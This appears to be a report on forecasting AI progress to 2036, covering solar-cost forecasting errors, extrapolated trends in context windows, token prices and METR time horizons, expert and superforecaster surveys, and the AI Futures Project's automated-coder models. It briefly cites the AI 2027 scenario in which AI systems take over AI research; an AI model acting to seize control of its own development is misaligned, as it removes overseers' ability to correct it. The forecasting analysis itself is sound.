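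Solar power is the best-documented case of forecasters underestimating how fast costs would fall. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020, all from the large models that inform climate policy. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with the 23% implied by the average projection.

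The trend was visible in the price record all along. The builders of many of the models set floors on costs, and real costs repeatedly fell below them. Way and colleagues note that a simple Wright's law forecast published in 2010 came much closer to the 2020 cost. Professional caution may also have played a part. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even after solar costs had fallen that much. The underestimates have continued. According to pv magazine, current prices already matched about half of the cost projections for 2050 in one review.

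Official forecasts have also been too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond mention that for decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

Solar costs probably keep falling because production keeps growing, so the fall should slow when growth does. The energy supplied by solar panels grew 44% a year for 30 years while costs fell about 10% a year, or 18% for every doubling in energy supplied. If growth slowed to 10% a year, each doubling would take more than seven years and costs would fall less than 3% a year. Token use can't keep growing at its 2026 pace for a decade. If Wright's law holds for AI, prices will therefore fall more slowly by the early 2030s, even without other obstacles.

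### The AI rates carried forward to 2036

The table below applies several measured rates of AI progress over ten years. The starting points are a million-token context window, Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, a task that costs $1, and Claude Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon.

| Measure | Rate | Change over ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 30-fold a year (Epoch AI) | 6 × 10^14-fold | 6 × 10^20 tokens |
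| Context window | One doubling a year (Rickard) | 1,024-fold | 1 billion tokens |
| Token price | 40% fall a year (Zhu) | 165-fold | 2.4 cents per million |
| Token price | 10-fold fall a year (Appenzeller) | 10^10-fold | $4 × 10^-10 per million |
| Cost of a fixed test score | 13-fold fall a year (Emberson and Roodman) | 1.4 × 10^11-fold | $7 × 10^-12 |
| 50% time horizon | One doubling every 207 days (Kwa and colleagues) | 205,000-fold | 1,600 working years |
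| 50% time horizon | One doubling every four months (recent pace) | 1 billion-fold | 8.6 million working years |

The first entry, 6 × 10^20 tokens, is not credible. Everyone alive would have to talk nonstop for nearly 700 years to produce that many tokens, far more than people have ever written. Even with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's very small cache, storing the keys and values for that much text would take more than six trillion H100 chips. A billion-token window would need about twelve, so it is technically conceivable. Whether anyone sells one depends on demand and on how accurately models can use it.

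Of the price falls, the 165-fold one is the most plausible. If recent trends last, better hardware alone could cut prices by a factor of 14 to 54, leaving a factor of 3 to 12 for algorithms and competition. A 10-billion-fold fall is about 5,000 times larger than the full projection from hardware and algorithms combined. After such a fall, one dollar would buy about two novels' worth of text for every person on Earth. Delivering the text, storing it and billing for it would each cost more than generating it, so the price would no longer reflect what customers pay.

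The 13-fold rate is also too fast for a score from 2026, which will be ten years old by 2036. At the slower rate that Emberson and Roodman measured after two years, the price would fall by a factor of 5 million. Few people will still be buying that level of performance by then, so its price may not be measured.

Time horizons stop being meaningful well before 2036, because nobody can time a person on a task that takes longer than a career. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours. The horizon passes that length in early 2033 if it doubles every 207 days, and in 2030 if it doubles every four months. A large organisation does a project of 1,600 working years by dividing the work among many people, so the project may not count as one long task.

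For seven years of data and the shocks typical of such a fast trend, Farmer and Lafond's rule gives a rough 95% range from about two working months to 15 million working years, so the 1,600 years should count for little as a forecast. The rule is based on cost data and on slower trends, so the range may well be too narrow. People could still set and time a task at the lower end of the range.

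## Forecasts by experts, forecasting platforms and scenario models

A fitted line is based only on the past values of a measure. Forecasters can also consider how much computing developers will be able to afford, whether AI will speed up its own development, and how much to trust a benchmark. They have published such forecasts for the length of task that AI agents can complete and for broader milestones that depend on it, some of which extend past 2036. For context windows and token prices, the only projections that extend that far seem to be fitted lines.

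### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also surveys superforecasters, who have outstanding records in predicting events, and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The table shows the median answers to two questions about METR's 80% horizon.

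| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Even chance of an eight-hour 80% horizon by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two forecasts.

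The experts' two medians imply a sharp slowdown. Growth from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026 would mean one doubling about every seven months, while growth from there to eight hours in 2030 would mean one every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers imply one doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026. These figures are rough because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same people. Some slowing at high success rates would fit OpenAI's records of its own research, in which the 80% horizon hardly grew between March and October.

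On METR's tasks, though, 2030 already looks too late. The 80% horizon was about a tenth of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 and about a fifth for Mythos Preview. At those ratios, the 50% horizon of 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra would mean an 80% horizon of four to eight hours in September 2026. This range is an estimate, but one more doubling would raise even its lower end to eight hours.

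The institute also asked when most of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% chances gives roughly a 20% overall chance by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036. Superforecasters put the median date at 2047.

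The cost condition is the closest thing to a price forecast in the survey's published highlights, but a date for meeting both conditions doesn't show what the forecasters expect for cost alone. Later surveys are about other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic backsliding, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers health and income.

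Forecast dates for AGI depend heavily on the wording of the question. *AI Futures Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, even though a machine that met the first description could presumably do every job. The paper also cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold that gave an even chance of AGI by 2030. Forecasts of the length of task that AI agents can complete are at least easier to check than forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

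### How a time horizon becomes a date

Kokotajlo and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The group's later model estimates when AI companies will have an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.

The calculation starts from METR's 80% horizons and extends the trend to the horizon an automated coder would need. The model expresses that requirement as effective compute, the amount of computing used in training, adjusted upwards for better methods. It then simulates how fast effective compute will grow, allowing for limits on chips, energy, investment and hiring, and for the help researchers get from AI. The group runs the simulation many times with different assumptions to produce a range of dates. Kokotajlo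 and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the assumptions rest on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

One of those guesses is whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier or harder than the last. In a simplified version that uses calendar time, if the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

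or simply n × T when r is 1. If r is below 1, the total can never exceed T / (1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. With a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter, that happens after 40 months.

The required horizon is also a guess. Kokotajlo wonders whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. The table starts from Mythos Preview's horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026, and the first doubling takes four months.

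| 80% horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter | All doublings equal | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | September 2027 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| One working year | April 2028 | April 2029 | December 2030 |
| 100 working years | December 2028 | July 2031 | March 2038 |

The choice of requirement shifts the date by little more than a year if doublings get shorter, but by almost ten years if they get longer. In the group's full model, according to METR (2026), changing this one parameter can move the arrival of the first automated coder to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

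The main argument for shorter doubling times is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. METR also finds this argument persuasive, but it doesn't show when the faster growth will start. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that faster growth has already started for 50% horizons on software tasks whose results are easy to check.

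The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's results, and all four matched equally well. A straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches a 125-year horizon between June 2031 and October 2033, while a line that bends upwards reaches it between July 2028 and March 2032. The reanalysis also concludes that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold, because METR does not allow for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length.

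Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that such a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. At the end of 2026 the METR series was almost eight years old and its fast phase was three years old. The rule would therefore extend the whole series to about 2034 and the fast phase to the end of 2029, both short of 2036.

### Three revisions in nine months

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. When it replaced the *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its forecast date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Corrections to the model caused more of that change than new evidence about AI did. The old version had left out diminishing returns to research, and a programming error had exaggerated how much AI would help researchers before full automation. Fixing these two problems added about two years. Expecting slower growth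 in computing and staff added another year, and so did counting the computing that experiments need.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier in response to new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Opus 4.6 and made a judgment call to cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

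The latest update, from August, relies less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers. They expect the gain over working without AI, which is uplift minus one, to grow exponentially:

time needed = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

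Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives about 21 months, or May 2028. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and he takes 1.04 as something like a lower bound for the current uplift. Starting from 1.04 adds almost two years. METR believes its numbers were too low, because developers who expected to benefit from AI were less willing to join a study that might have them work without it.

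The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. With Kokotajlo's estimates, the three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he supplied the estimates for all three. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing values.

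They haven't agreed on a single forecast either. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, so regulation or voluntary pauses would delay the real dates.

### Will progress slow down or speed up?

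Forecasters who expect a slowdown usually argue that the inputs can't keep growing at their present rate. Kokotajlo and colleagues see a significant chance that growth will slow soon as companies run into limits on chip production, energy, investment and recruitment. They also expect the recent boost from reinforcement learning to fade once it takes up most of developers' training compute. Toby Ord argues that this kind of training uses compute inefficiently. If so, further gains would become harder to achieve once compute grows more slowly.

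The best reply is that software may make up the difference, since better software contributes more to progress than additional computing in most of the group's simulations. Expectations of a slowdown have also been premature so far. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, but in April he revised his estimate of the current trend upwards. He could still prove right, because that period has not ended.

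People who expect faster progress mostly point to AI's growing role in AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI report that their models do a rising share of this work. According to Lifland and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding uplift at 1.25 in one survey and 4 in another seven months later. If AI makes researchers faster, they can build a better AI sooner, which can then speed up research further.

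Ramez Naam replies that this feedback still looks weak, citing the flat 80% horizon in OpenAI's data and the lack of fully autonomous research tasks at Anthropic. OpenAI's later figures and METR's November estimate of faster progress are evidence against his view. But those gains were on longer or clearly defined tasks, and they could have happened without much change in how much work people can safely hand over.

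Faster coding also speeds up research much less than the uplift figures suggest. If coding takes up a share c of the work and AI makes it u times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − c) + c / u)

If coding is half the work of research, making it four times as fast makes research 1.6 times as fast, and even instantaneous coding would only double research speed. The other half includes choosing experiments and waiting for computing capacity to run them. To more than double research speed, AI would have to become good at judging which experiments are worth running. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this skill research taste and model it separately from coding for this reason.

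Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in the belief that AI will soon improve itself, because it helps them attract investors, customers and staff. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up work also rely partly on employees' judgments of their own productivity. A gain can't be assumed, because in a randomised METR trial experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Company researchers' views still deserve some weight, since the tools have improved a great deal since then and these researchers see models that outsiders don't. The AI Futures Project has no models to sell, but it proposes AI regulation based partly on its forecasts, so it isn't neutral either.

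In another study, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress will accelerate threefold. According to METR (2025), their median estimates rose to 20.5% and 18%, respectively, when they assumed that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Both groups considered faster growth in physical computing unlikely and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements made after a model's initial training. They thought that beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would not be very informative, because many already expected it by 2027.

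AI passed that point early. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, where 1 is the human baseline. Month-long projects are still a more useful test, but they are far more expensive to set and time.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Epoch AI took these results from a survey in which 421 people predicted developments in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about the pace of progress.

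| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

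Two forecasts were almost exact, and of the others, some were too high and some too low. Some people underestimated Cybench scores because they thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The SWE-bench Verified forecast was only a little early. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in the first half of 2026. The revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure, but mostly because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year and many people had expected it to only double or triple.

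The Forecasting Research Institute's panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A later survey included a forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competition programming, and the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*).

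*AI 2027* mostly erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Its forecast for OpenAI's revenue was slightly low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. The 65% is an average across categories of predictions, and averaging individual predictions instead gives 75%. By August 2026, their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%.

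For time horizons, the grade depends on the version of the forecast. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the published graph, which contained an error. Even the central trajectory then steepens, reaching an 80% horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. That forecast was on track at the end of 2025, but if Astra's 80% horizon was four to eight hours, the forecast was 15 to 30 times too high by autumn 2026, or somewhat less after allowing for the remaining months of the year. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours was much closer, but it was made a year later.

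A forecast can also fail because one input is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI with an economic impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, and her median date for such an AI was 2050. A retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds that she was about right on spending and hardware but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by around 200%. She based her assumption mainly on a study of AlexNet, an early image-recognition system. Matching AlexNet's performance left less room for improvement than building better frontier models did.

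Accuracy over a single year doesn't reliably show who will be right later. Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the 2025 survey, but within weeks of making her 2026 forecasts she thought the software ones were far too conservative. In the same survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. The two groups disagree partly about how much benchmark scores reveal about useful work, and two forecasters can agree on every score for the next year while expecting very different things of 2036.
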